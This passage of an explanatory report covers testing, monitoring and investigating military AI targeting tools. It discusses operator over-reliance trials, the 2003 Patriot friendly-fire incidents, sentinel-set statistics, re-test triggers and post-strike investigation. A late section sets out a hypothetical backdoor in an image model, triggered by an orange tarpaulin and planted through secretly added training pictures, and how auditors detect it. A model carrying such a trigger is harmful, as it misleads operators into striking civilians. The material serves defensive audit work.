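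The planted errors should be mistakes that the tool made in earlier tests, because invented ones are often too easy to spot. An operator who rejects a cow marked as a launcher may still accept a water tanker marked as one. The set should also include launchers that the tool missed and sites with outdated records, because operators may catch one kind of mistake but miss another.

Testers should show every case both with and without the tool, but to different operators, so that nobody sees a case twice and remembers the answer. For example, half the operators can use the tool on the first set of clips and work alone on the second, while the other half do the reverse. Testers then score the tool by itself on both sets. This gives the error rates of people alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same cases.

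### How often the machine should be wrong

In the aircraft experiments, about half of the advice was wrong. That gave researchers plenty of errors to study, but an operator who noticed a real tool was wrong half the time would soon stop trusting it. So if 2% of the launcher marker's boxes are wrong in service, about 2% should be wrong in the trial.

Over-reliance is hard to measure because realistic errors are rare. Testers need about 96 errors to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that operators accept. If the machine errs in 2% of cases, that takes 4,800 cases, or 120 for each of 40 operators. Each operator would see only two or three errors, so the trial could measure the unit's performance but not any one person's. Giving four operators 1,200 cases each would produce the same number of errors but weaker evidence about the unit, because the result would depend heavily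 on those four people.

Testers who can't run that many cases may have to raise the error rate, say to 10%, which needs only 960 cases. The higher rate will probably make operators look better at catching errors than they are, so testers should say in the report that the rate was raised. If possible, they should also run a smaller group at 2% to see whether operators catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

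Planted errors should come at unpredictable points, including late in the shift and after a long run of right answers, when operators are most likely to have stopped checking. Testing only the first hour may underestimate over-reliance. Operators will also know they are in a trial and may check more carefully than usual. Mixing the test cases into a routine exercise, without saying which ones count, can reduce this effect.

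### Reading the result

Testers should also run the trial at more than one pace. Suppose 80 operators take part, and half of them get 20 seconds for each box while the others get three minutes. Each group sees 4,800 boxes, of which 96 are wrong:

| | 20 seconds | Three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boxes that operators reject | 24 of 96 | 60 of 96 |
| Right boxes that operators reject | 47 of 4,704 | 47 of 4,704 |
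| Errors by the team | 119 | 83 |
| Errors by the machine alone | 96 | 96 |

When operators have three minutes, they catch 63% of the errors, and the team makes fewer errors than the machine would alone. When they have 20 seconds, they catch only 25%, and the team makes more. They would have to catch 47 of the 96 errors, or 49%, for the team to match the machine. Whoever signs the tool's error limits should also sign this pass mark beforehand, along with a separate limit on errors that operators accept and that would kill civilians.

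Operators at the fast pace let through twice as many wrong boxes as those at the slow pace, but the two groups accept nearly the same share of all boxes (98.5% and 97.8%). An auditor who saw only these acceptance rates in the approval log might conclude that the groups were equally careful.

If the hurried operators do badly, the cause could be the machine's authority or the lack of time. To find out which, testers can give a third group 20 seconds and tell them that a human analyst drew the boxes. If this group accepts just as many wrong boxes, the operators don't trust the machine more than they would a person, and teaching them to be more sceptical of AI will probably do little good while they have only 20 seconds.

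## Reducing over-reliance through training, screens and procedure

An army whose operators accept too many wrong boxes has to find out why before it can choose a remedy. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the problem. The bias is weak if the operator who approved the strike on the water tanker never looked at the people filling buckets, and a better screen might help. It is strong if the operator saw them and believed the box anyway, in which case the operator has to learn that the tool can be wrong. The paper does not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias, and the main remedy for those is more time.

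### Three friendly-fire incidents in 2003

The best-documented military case of over-reliance involves Patriot, a US Army system older than today's AI that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies threats and an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March 2003 (some accounts give the 23rd), during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The equipment that should have identified it as friendly had failed. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the cockpit warning light had failed too, so the crew didn't know. The aircraft descended rapidly towards a Patriot battery about a minute's flight away. The Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had less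 than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. They fired, and killed both men on board.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any shot, so they had units put their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, according to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), who led an Army study of the crews' performance. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. The National Interest's *Fact* reports that the pilot saw the missile coming and tried to dodge it, but it killed him.

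In the third incident, Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the fighter bombed the Patriot's radar.

American Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives this as a friendly-fire rate of 18%. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The 18% figure also doesn't measure how often Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft, because it leaves out those that Patriot tracked correctly.

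The standby order was meant to reduce over-reliance, but it failed because it changed what a familiar command did. Crews need to practise with a safeguard like that before anyone depends on it.

### What Patriot crews had learnt to do

When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. The mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system for nuclear war, in which commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Its apparent success made the Army complacent. By 2002, the Army had made automatic mode the default in its official guidance.

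Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training never covered this. After 1991, the Army shortened training and staffed crews with less experienced people. Officers practised mainly against ballistic missiles, and their skill at keeping track of everything else in the sky had atrophied, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Army investigators criticised the training as "rote drills". Hawley quotes a description of the culture: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

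In at least one of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the shot, so the formal human check did not prevent the mistake.

Over-reliance was only part of the cause. A summary by the UK Ministry of Defence also lists Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles, the rules of engagement, and the fact that the battery was operating autonomously. (In air defence, this means without direction from a higher headquarters.)

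### How much the comparison with AEGIS can show

The US Navy's AEGIS system has much the same modes as Patriot, up to firing by itself while people watch. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the Navy uses AEGIS with how the Army uses Patriot. On an AEGIS ship, several qualified sailors work to identify each radar track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may be faulty, and tells crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unknown contact. The Army, by contrast, had two people operate Patriot from a van and taught them to trust the system.

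The Navy's approach had its own disaster in 1988, when the crew of the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. AEGIS had correctly identified it as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew did not seem to take this in and reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

The comparison is good evidence that people can rely on similar automation to different degrees, but weak evidence that the Navy's approach is safer. The services differ in much besides doctrine, including crew size and the threats they expect. Kahn and colleagues don't count the correct decisions in either service, so there are no error rates to compare. The Navy's accident also killed about a hundred times as many people.

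The 1991 manual also came out three years after the Vincennes incident, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learnt. Its advice is that crews should assume a contact is an enemy if they are short of time and get no correct identification signal. A crew that followed this advice might well have shot down the Tornado too.

The records from the Patriot case are stronger evidence than the comparison, because the guidance and drills came before the incidents and encouraged what the crews then did.

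### Practice with the system's real failures

Operators who have seen a tool's mistakes can learn when to check its output. For the launcher marker, trainers could use clips of water tankers in dust, launchers under netting, and sites with outdated records, and tell trainees after each answer whether they were right. The set also needs difficult cases in which the tool is right, or trainees will learn to reject its output whenever a case is difficult. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

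The evidence that such training works is thin. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than young civilians, but their training may not be the reason. When the Army prepared a unit for a test of upgraded Patriot software in 2006, the unit completed its training events without reaching the required standard, and friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still too frequent in the test. By 2017, trainees were practising with such incidents and learning how to question the system's classifications. But their training was not much longer than before, and Hawley writes that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events didn't follow the script. The Army never fully adopted the changes its researchers had recommended, so these results don't prove that better training would fail.

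Training mainly requires experienced people's time. Hawley complains that the Army moves Patriot operators to other jobs before they become proficient. Knowledge of a tool's weak spots also goes out of date when the supplier retrains the model, so a unit that gets a new model every month would need new training cases every month.

Training can't keep people attentive indefinitely. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect constant vigilance from people in that job.

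### What the screen should show

The way a machine presents its advice can strongly affect how much operators over-rely on it. In a flight simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, a checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using an automated checklist, 75% did so, compared with 25% of those using a traditional one. Other research they cite found more automation bias when a system recommended a specific action than when it only helped with the analysis. A label such as "possible launcher" may therefore be safer than an instruction such as "strike this vehicle".

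Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) proposes that screens show how far a confidence score can be trusted, for example "92% confident with ±15% calibration error". Many operators wouldn't know how to use that figure. "In dust, 85 of 100 boxes with this score were right" would be clearer, if testers have the data to support it.

The article also recommends that the screen show when sensors last updated and which sources contributed. In the strike on the waterworks, a line reading "depot record last checked eight years ago" might have prompted somebody to look again. The article also recommends showing when two databases copied the same record, because the operator might otherwise count them as two sources. It gives no trial results for these proposals.

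More information can also make a screen worse. When the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 shut off over the Atlantic in 2009, a rapid series of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to recognise that the aircraft had stalled. Alerts are also easy to ignore, and the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot had ignored several.

Explaining the machine's reasoning may not help either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite studies in which explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, and sometimes made them accept more.

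Another option is to ask for the operator's judgement first. The operator watches the clip, enters "launcher", "truck" or "can't tell", and only then sees the machine's answer. The operator therefore forms an independent opinion, and the auditor has a record of it. Participants in the aircraft experiments all answered first, so those results can't show how much the order helps. The method takes extra time, and a bored operator may enter anything to make the machine's answer appear. It also can't fully apply when the tool's job is to find one vehicle in a huge image, though the screen could show the operator the part the tool picked out, without a label.

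### Reflection machines and defeaters

A reflection machine is software that shows the operator questions about a recommendation instead of giving its own answer. For the tanker, the questions might include "What else could this vehicle be?" or "What would you expect to see nearby if it were a launcher?" Developers are exploring such tools in medicine. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that armed forces could use them at important decision points to help operators think, rather than as another stage of approval.

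A defeater is a warning that gives the operator a specific reason to doubt the recommendation. Some defeaters challenge the data behind the recommendation, for example "Dust has reduced the image quality below the tested range." Others challenge its conclusion, such as "The local water authority lists a pumping station at this address." Jovchevski and colleagues think the second kind is better suited to countering automation bias because it shows the operator the contrary evidence.

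A reflection machine takes time, and operators may learn to type the same acceptable answer every day. Defeaters are quicker to read, but somebody has to connect the system to the data that could contradict it, and if there are too many defeaters, operators will start to dismiss them unread. The paper makes a philosophical case for both tools and has no experiment of its own, so an army should test them in some units before buying them for all.

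### Six minutes per recommendation

Many armed forces offer human approval as their main safeguard, but reviewers may not have enough time for it. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day, and ten reviewers share them equally and work ten hours each. Each reviewer has 600 minutes for 100 recommendations, or six minutes per recommendation. If meals, handovers and reports take two and a half hours, that falls to four and a half minutes.

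Now suppose that a proper check takes 15 minutes, because the reviewer has to watch the whole clip, find a second source and confirm how old the records are. Ten reviewers can do 300 such checks a day, which leaves no time for the other 700 recommendations. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, there are 50 errors a day. Even if the proper checks caught every error they covered, about 35 of the 50 would get through, each with a person's approval in the log. Checking all 1,000 properly would take 34 reviewers.

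Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process. If the same ten people covered three stages, they would have 90 seconds for each review. An auditor can do this calculation from a staff roster and a day's log before looking at any software. The number of reviewers for the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran does not seem to be public.

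### Second checks, time limits and the right to refuse

A second reviewer helps only if the check is independent and the first reviewer doesn't lose too much time. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors in six minutes but only 35% in three. Two reviewers with three minutes each would together catch about 58%, slightly less than one reviewer with six. They would catch even fewer errors if the second could see that the first had approved. And if both relied on the same outdated list of depots, the second check wouldn't catch errors in that list.

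A minimum review time, during which the approval button is disabled, stops the fastest approvals but can't make anyone look at the screen. A limit on cases per reviewer addresses the shortage of time more directly, but the rules must also cover cases over the limit, which should wait or lapse. If those cases go through without review on busy days, the limit makes things worse.

Reviewers also need real authority to reject the machine's recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that requiring operators to justify disagreement at length, while letting them agree with one click, discourages them from disagreeing. A unit could require a short reason whether the operator agrees or disagrees.

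In an experiment cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, holding people accountable reduced errors only when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped choose the target. This may do little good if the unit judges that person by how many targets they approve each day.

### When caution costs lives

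These checks take time, which operators sometimes don't have. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on examining each track may let some through. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This prevented more friendly fire, and no more missiles came after the change, but asking permission often takes longer than a missile's flight.

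Sometimes a person's intervention makes an accident more likely. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies the plane more reliably then.

When decisions take seconds, as in missile defence, most of the human judgement has to come earlier, when commanders decide where and against what the system may fire by itself. A building on a target list will usually still be there in an hour, so there is time for a 15-minute check. Armies should therefore set review times by type of target instead of applying the pace of missile defence to everything.

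### Checking that a remedy works

An auditor can start with override records, which show how often operators reject the machine's advice. A low rate alone proves little, because the machine may be accurate. Comparing the rate across conditions is more informative. Suppose tests show that 2% of boxes are wrong in clear air and 15% in dust, but operators reject 3% in both. They then catch at most a fifth of the errors in dust.

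Other records can show that a remedy isn't working in practice. If the approval button unlocks after 60 seconds and most approvals come at 61 seconds, operators are probably just waiting for it to unlock. If officers send refused targets to other reviewers until somebody approves them, the right to refuse has little effect.

The best check is to put unannounced test cases, some with wrong recommendations, into the ordinary queue. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when. A technical block must keep these cases from reaching a weapon, and testers must prove the block works before they use it.

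To measure the effect of a new screen or procedure, the army can assign it to some shifts at random. Suppose the shifts without it catch 30 of 100 planted errors and the shifts with it catch 45. The true improvement could be from about 2 to 28 percentage points, so the army would need more cases to estimate how much the change helps. It should also repeat the test after a few months, when operators are used to the questions and warnings.

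The test must include correct recommendations, because warnings can make operators reject those too. Suppose again that operators reject 30 of 100 wrong boxes and 45 of 900 right ones. With warnings, they reject 60 wrong boxes and 135 right ones, so total errors rise from 115 to 175. They spare 30 more civilian vehicles but miss 90 more launchers, so the warnings are worth having only if hitting a civilian vehicle is more than three times as bad as missing a launcher.

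## Monitoring and re-testing a system in service

Software that marks launchers in images may pass its tests and still be unreliable six months later, even if its code hasn't changed. The enemy may have started hanging water tanks on its launchers, the unit may have moved from farmland to desert, or the camera lens may have been scratched. The advocacy group ARI, citing a podcast about Manson's book on Maven, reports that Maven's image recognition was trained on pictures of Afghanistan and was of little use when Americans tried to track refugees in Ukraine with it in 2022, until they added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

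The supplier may also replace the model, perhaps several times a year under the Pentagon's 30-day fielding target. An agentic system can change through its memory alone, as in the warship example. Users change too, and the things to monitor in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* include misuse, loss of human skill, and changes in data and operating conditions.

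Sometimes only people's knowledge of a system changes. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper from the Asser Institute in The Hague, gives the hypothetical example of drones that misidentify civilians wearing a local clothing pattern as targets when viewed from one particular angle. The fault was there from the start, but testers had no reason to try that angle.

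### What the log must contain

A log should let an investigator reconstruct a recommendation months later. For the strike on the water tanker, it might look like this:

| What to record | Example | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The file's hash; boxes appear above 80% confidence | Was this the version that testers accepted? |
| Inputs and their age | Video from two seconds earlier; depot record from eight years earlier | Was the information out of date? |
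| Output and confidence | "Launcher", 93% | Was the machine wrong, and how sure was it? |
| What the operator saw | The box and the depot's name, but not the record's age | Could the operator have noticed the error? |
| What the operator did, and how fast | Approved after four seconds; opened no second source | Did anyone check? |
| What happened afterwards | Strike on a vehicle; report of civilian deaths | Was the recommendation right? |

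The log should include a copy of the screen, because the layout may change with the next update. The time taken also needs context, since four seconds is very short for an operator who has just seen the vehicle but may be enough for one who had already watched it for ten minutes.

Kwik compares such records to the flight recorders in airliners and notes that the AEGIS combat system has something similar. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) gives Pentagon testers a checklist for checking whether a system's requirements cover activity logging, performance monitoring, model replacement and a way for users to report errors.

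An agent's log also has to contain every source it queried, every tool it used and every item it read from memory. Testers can use the recorded responses to replay a run without contacting the live sources. This reproduces what happened in that run, but not how the agent would behave with other data. To trace an error to a bad memory, testers also need to know where each item came from, which the agent has to record when it stores the item. Richard and colleagues say that developers rarely have agents record this.

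### A sentinel score of 86%

There is no settled way to monitor AI in service. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a literature review, quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on methods.

Testers can check whether a system has changed by regularly running it on a sentinel set, a secret, fixed collection of cases with known answers. Suppose the army has a large bank of such cases, and the accepted version of the launcher marker got 90% of them right. Each week, a unit runs its tool on 400 independent cases drawn at random from the bank, so an enemy who captures the unit's computer gets only a small part of the bank. One week the tool gets 344 right, or 86%.

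The standard error, which measures how much a score varies by chance, is √(0.9 × 0.1/400), or 1.5 percentage points. The score is 4 points low, or about 2.7 standard errors. An unchanged tool would do this badly only about one week in 150, so the auditor should investigate:

1. Check that the unit ran the right cases and compared them with the right answers.
2. Compare the hashes of the model and settings with those of the accepted version.
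3. Run a reference copy of the accepted version on the same 400 cases. If it also gets 344 right, the unit simply drew hard cases. If it gets 360 right, the unit's tool has changed.
4. Examine the cases on which the two copies differ. If nearly all of them are dusty, for example, somebody may have altered the software that sharpens the video.
5. Count false flags and missed launchers separately, because the extra errors could be mostly civilian trucks.

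In the meantime, the unit can require a second source for every box. Step 3 may settle the question in minutes for an image model, but for a language model the auditor has to run both copies several times.

Weekly testing makes a false alarm more likely, because chance gets 52 opportunities a year to produce a low score. The army can set a stricter alarm limit, but then it will miss more real problems:

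| Alarm at or below | False alarm in one week | At least one false alarm in a year | Chance of detecting a real fall to 86% in its first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 3.1% | 81% | 74% |
| 86% | 0.7% | 29% | 52% |
| 85% | 0.1% | 5% | 30% |

If 20 units run the test and the limit is 86%, the army should expect about seven false alarms a year. That is tolerable if each alarm leads to a quick comparison with the reference copy, but not if it grounds the drones for a week.

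A control chart plots the weekly scores against such a limit. It catches sudden drops well but is slow to catch small ones. If accuracy falls to 88% and stays there, a limit of 85% will take about 24 weeks on average to trigger an alarm. A running total detects small drops faster. Each week, testers subtract the score from 89% and add the result to the total, resetting the total to zero if it goes negative. With an alarm at 6 points, they will detect the fall to 88% after about seven weeks on average and get a false alarm less than once a decade.

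The reference score has to stay fixed. Some monitoring software keeps recalculating what is normal from recent results, so a tool that loses a little accuracy every week may never trigger an alarm. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using such software to detect sudden changes and pairing it with a fixed reference.

### Changes in the incoming data

Re-testing a system on stored cases can't show whether conditions have changed since those cases were collected. If the enemy hangs water tanks on every launcher, the tool will still get 90% of the old pictures right, even if it fails on new ones.

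Testers can look for such changes by comparing incoming video with the video from the acceptance test. They might track brightness, vehicle size, the share of dusty frames, confidence scores and the number of boxes per hour. They don't need to know which boxes are right to do this. If 12% of the test frames were dusty but 45% of this month's are, the unit is relying heavily on the tool in conditions that made up little of the test.

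A change in the data doesn't prove that the tool has got worse. The number of boxes may double because the enemy has brought up more launchers. With enough data, even trivial changes will be statistically significant. In 100,000 independent frames, a rise in the dusty share from 12% to 12.5% is nearly five standard errors but would hardly affect accuracy. Testers should therefore set limits according to how much a change would matter. They may also miss important changes, because a launcher with a water tank can be exactly as bright and large as one without.

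Testers can monitor an agent's behaviour as well as its data, for example how often it queries each source and in what order. They can also keep a frozen copy of the agent with its original memory and give it a sample of the inputs the fielded agent receives. If the frozen copy labels a contact "unknown" and the fielded agent labels it a fishing boat, accumulated memory is a likely cause. Someone still has to find out which answer is right, because the memory may have made the fielded agent more accurate.

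### Why confirmed outcomes are scarce and biased

The most direct check is to compare the tool's recommendations with what was actually at the site. This is often impossible in war, because the site may be behind enemy lines, the strike may have destroyed the evidence, and the aircraft that could look again may be needed elsewhere. Kwik cites research which found that the US military devotes too few resources to collecting data after strikes, and that the data are often incomplete. Most assessments measure whether the strike achieved its military aim and rarely cover its effect on civilians.

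The confirmed cases can be badly unrepresentative. Suppose the tool draws 1,000 boxes, of which 100 are wrong, and operators approve 855 right ones and 70 wrong ones. The army strikes all 925 vehicles. A burning launcher often sets off its own rockets, so analysts confirm 90% of the correct strikes. They identify only 20% of the mistakes, because a burnt tanker looks much like a burnt launcher. Their records contain about 770 correct strikes and 14 mistakes, an error rate of 1.8%. The true error rate is 7.6% for the strikes and 10% for the tool.

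A better method is to draw a random sample of boxes, including ones that operators rejected, and have a separate team investigate each one. The sample should also include some video in which the tool marked nothing, so the team can find launchers the tool missed. The team should report the cases it can't resolve. If it finds 60 boxes right, 5 wrong and 35 unresolved, the error rate in the sample is somewhere between 5% and 40%. That range is wide, but dividing 5 by 65 would ignore the unresolved cases.

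Combining reports from many units can also reveal a problem that no single unit would notice. In Kwik's drone example, each platoon commander sees only an isolated accident. Suppose each of 12 platoons would normally expect 0.2 such errors a month. Any one platoon then has an 18% chance of at least one error in a month, so a single report is unremarkable. But if nine platoons report one each in the same month, the army has nine errors when it would expect 2.4. A total that high would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 months.

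### What should force a re-test

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Kwik quotes, requires a new senior review when a variant of an approved autonomous weapon falls outside what the earlier review covered. The relevant changes are to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the enemy countermeasures it is likely to face. This is a sensible list for other military AI too, but "substantially differ", the directive's threshold for such changes, leaves a lot of room for argument. An army could agree on the size of the re-test in advance:

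| Event | Minimum re-test |
|---|---|
| New map software, same model | Replay stored scenes through the whole system and compare the results |
| New confidence threshold | Recalculate false flags and missed launchers from saved scores |
| New camera | Film the same vehicles with the old and new cameras |
| New terrain, season or enemy disguise | Run new trials in that condition |
| New or retrained model | Repeat the full test, the search for backdoors and the trial with operators |
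| Agent gets a new tool, source or partner | Test the whole team of agents again |
| Sentinel alarm, serious incident or newly discovered weakness | Restrict use, find the cause, then test the repair |

A new model should go through the full test even if its average score is better. Suppose the old version got 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 920. It may have corrected 50 old errors and made 30 new ones, 20 of them on water tankers. Operators who have learnt where the old version fails won't expect the new errors.

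Richard and colleagues also describe how American medical-device regulators reduce the work by letting manufacturers get approval in advance for a limited range of later changes. An army could likewise approve small adjustments to the confidence threshold in advance, provided the supplier runs a named set of tests each time. For agents, Richard and colleagues discuss proposals under which a measured change in behaviour would trigger re-approval, as in aviation and nuclear power, though nobody has yet established how large that change should be.

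### Evidence with an expiry date and an owner

Because some of the evidence can only come from service, Richard and colleagues describe the decision to field an agent as "a continuing act". They propose to manage the remaining uncertainty by stating when each piece of evidence expires and who is responsible for it. For the launcher marker, such a statement might read:

> The evidence on false flags is valid until 30 September. It expires earlier if the supplier changes the model, the unit moves into terrain other than farmland or desert, or a second run confirms a sentinel score of 86% or lower. The head of the army's test branch is responsible for this evidence. Once it expires, operators may still use the tool for suggestions on where to look, but nobody may use its output to support a strike.

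A named owner can't assume that somebody else is watching for changes. But there is no proven way to choose the date, and a busy owner may renew the evidence without checking it. The last sentence of the statement is important because the owner would have little reason to test the tool again if it stayed in full use after the date, and commanders would demand a waiver if it shut down completely in the middle of a battle.

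Kwik proposes something similar for legal reviews. Reviewers would treat their first approval as provisional, keep collecting data from use, and change the approval quickly when they learn something new. In the drone example, they might ban the drones from regions where people wear the patterned clothing. Unlike most existing rules, this approach would cover a fault that was always there but has only just been discovered.

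Kwik concedes that repeated review goes beyond current law, because the wording of Article 36 covers a weapon only up to its adoption. A state could object that it doesn't repeat the legal review of a rocket after one freak malfunction, but this objection is weaker for a trained model, because every copy has the same hidden fault and will probably repeat the error in the same circumstances. Kwik's cases are hypothetical, so they can't show how many deaths repeated review would prevent.

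### Suspension, rollback and incident reports

When reports suggest a fault, a commander usually has to act before anyone knows the cause. In the drone example, Kwik considers three responses reasonable: stop using the drones, use them only after surveillance has found no local civilians in the area, or keep them for defence where no civilians are present. A commander who only checked for people in distinctive clothing would be taking too much risk, because the clothing is only a suspected cause. The restriction should cover every explanation that fits the reports, and the army can narrow it later.

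Suspending the tool requires a fallback, such as analysts who still practise finding launchers without it. The local commander should be able to suspend the tool immediately, but someone outside the unit should decide when to resume using it, after seeing a test of the repair. Switching off a missile defence system may be more dangerous than leaving it on, so its commanders may have to restrict where it operates instead.

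Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, requires the army to keep the old model, its settings and its signatures, and to practise the switch. If no written procedure exists for replacing a model, Pomales and Charnetzki recommend that testers ask for a live demonstration. The old version may not work with a new camera, and the evidence supporting its use may have expired.

An agent is harder to roll back, because reinstalling the old software leaves its memory in place. If the agent has wrongly recorded a warship as a fishing boat, deleting that entry may not be enough, since the error may have already spread to summaries and other agents' memories. Restoring last week's memory removes the error but also everything useful the agent has learnt since.

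Incident reports should include near misses, such as a wrong box that an operator caught at the last moment, because they reveal the fault before anyone dies. The reports have to reach every unit that uses the same model.

### When monitoring exposes sabotage

A sentinel set, like other accuracy tests, will usually miss a backdoor. But to use the backdoor, the attacker has to show the system the trigger, and the log may then record it.

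Suppose that over two months the launcher marker wrongly marks 15 tankers as launchers with very high confidence, and 12 of them have an orange tarpaulin. Only 3% of local tankers have one, so the auditor would expect fewer than one among the 15. The auditor can then digitally add the tarpaulin to 100 ordinary clips and remove it from the 12 suspicious ones. If the label changes nearly every time, the tarpaulin is causing the errors. The model could still have learned this shortcut by accident, so the auditor has to trace the training pictures it came from. Monitoring can also expose cruder tampering, for example if the sentinel answers change overnight when the supplier has announced no update.

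### Practical objections

On a classified network, the supplier often can't see the logs, and the people with access may lack the skill to interpret them. The army therefore needs its own analysts, who can send the supplier an unclassified description of a fault.

A disconnected unit can keep its log and run sentinel cases locally, but it won't learn about faults found by other units. Its tool could display a warning when its list of known faults has gone too long without an update. Shutting down automatically would be riskier, since an enemy could then disable the tool by jamming the radio link.

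Storage is a smaller problem than it looks because auditors don't need to keep all the video. At 5 megabits per second, 20 drones that each film for ten hours a day produce about 450 gigabytes daily. Keeping a 30-second clip for each of 1,000 recommendations takes only 19 gigabytes. Auditors also need a random sample of the other video to find missed launchers.

If operators had to spend 30 seconds filling in a form for each recommendation, 100 recommendations would take 50 minutes of every shift. The software should therefore record nearly everything automatically and give operators a single button for reporting a wrong recommendation. Operators may avoid the button if commanders use the reports to assign blame.

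Logs are also targets for intruders. Someone who copies a log may learn where units are, what they are looking for and which disguises work against the tool, and someone who alters it can hide sabotage. Encrypting the log and storing copies of its latest hash outside the system reduce these risks, and a field computer should keep only recent records where possible. But keeping no log is also risky, because an army then can't find out why its tool struck a tanker and may repeat the error.

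Following up on strikes takes more resources than any other part of monitoring. Kwik acknowledges that detailed tracking of civilian harm after every attack could divert surveillance aircraft and staff from other operations. An army that lacks the resources for this should still log every recommendation and run the sentinel cases, which require little, and investigate a random sample of strikes. If it investigates only the strikes that draw complaints, it will learn least about places where nobody can complain.

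## Working out what failed after a strike harms civilians

Suppose the army learns a week after the strike that the burnt vehicle was a water tanker. The log gives investigators the video, the 93% confidence score, the eight-year-old depot record and the operator's four-second approval. Any of the four problems could still have caused the strike, and the evidence that would show which one did is easy to destroy by accident. If a clerk corrects the depot list the next morning, nobody may be able to prove what it contained at the time of the strike.

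### The order of an investigation

1. Copy the log, the model file, its settings and every database as it stood at the time of the strike, and give the copies to someone outside the unit.
2. Rebuild the operator's screen second by second, including any warnings and how prominent they were.
3. Replay the original video through the same model. If the box or score comes out differently, the model or input isn't the one the unit used.
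4. Compare the source data with what was at the site on the day, using only information the army could have had before the strike.
5. Test for tampering by checking hashes and signatures, looking for a possible trigger, and tracing the training pictures.
6. Interview the operator, the commander, the people who maintain the depot list and the supplier's engineers.
7. Change one factor at a time and see whether the outcome changes.

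Investigators hold full interviews late because they ask better questions once they know what was on the screen. But people's memories change when they learn the outcome, so everyone involved should write a short account on the first day.

The findings would point to different problems:

| Finding | Points to | What to rule out first |
|---|---|---|
| The model marks far more tankers in dust than its specification allows | Malfunction | A specification that never covered dust |
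| The label changes when investigators remove the orange tarpaulin, and someone secretly added the training pictures behind it | Sabotage | A shortcut the model learnt by accident |
| The software met its specification, but the depot closed years ago | Unintended harm | A correct record that the software failed to load |
| Other operators reject the tanker without a box but accept it with one | Over-reliance | Too little time to check |

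### Changing one factor at a time

Investigators can replay the model as often as they like, but the operator can't decide again without knowing the answer. Instead, they can hide the case among routine ones and show it to other operators who haven't heard of it. Suppose they use four groups of 40:

| What the group sees | Operators who approve the strike |
|---|---|
| The original screen, for 20 seconds | 34 of 40 |
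| The same, without the box | 14 of 40 |
| The same, with the depot record corrected to "waterworks" | 8 of 40 |
| The original screen, for three minutes | 30 of 40 |

Removing the box prevents 20 of the 34 approvals, and correcting the record prevents 26. The total, 46, is more than 34 because many operators approved only when the box and the record agreed. So it would be a mistake to attribute a percentage of the strike to the box and the rest to the record. The extra time made little difference, and a gap of four operators could easily be chance.

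### When nobody recorded whether AI was used

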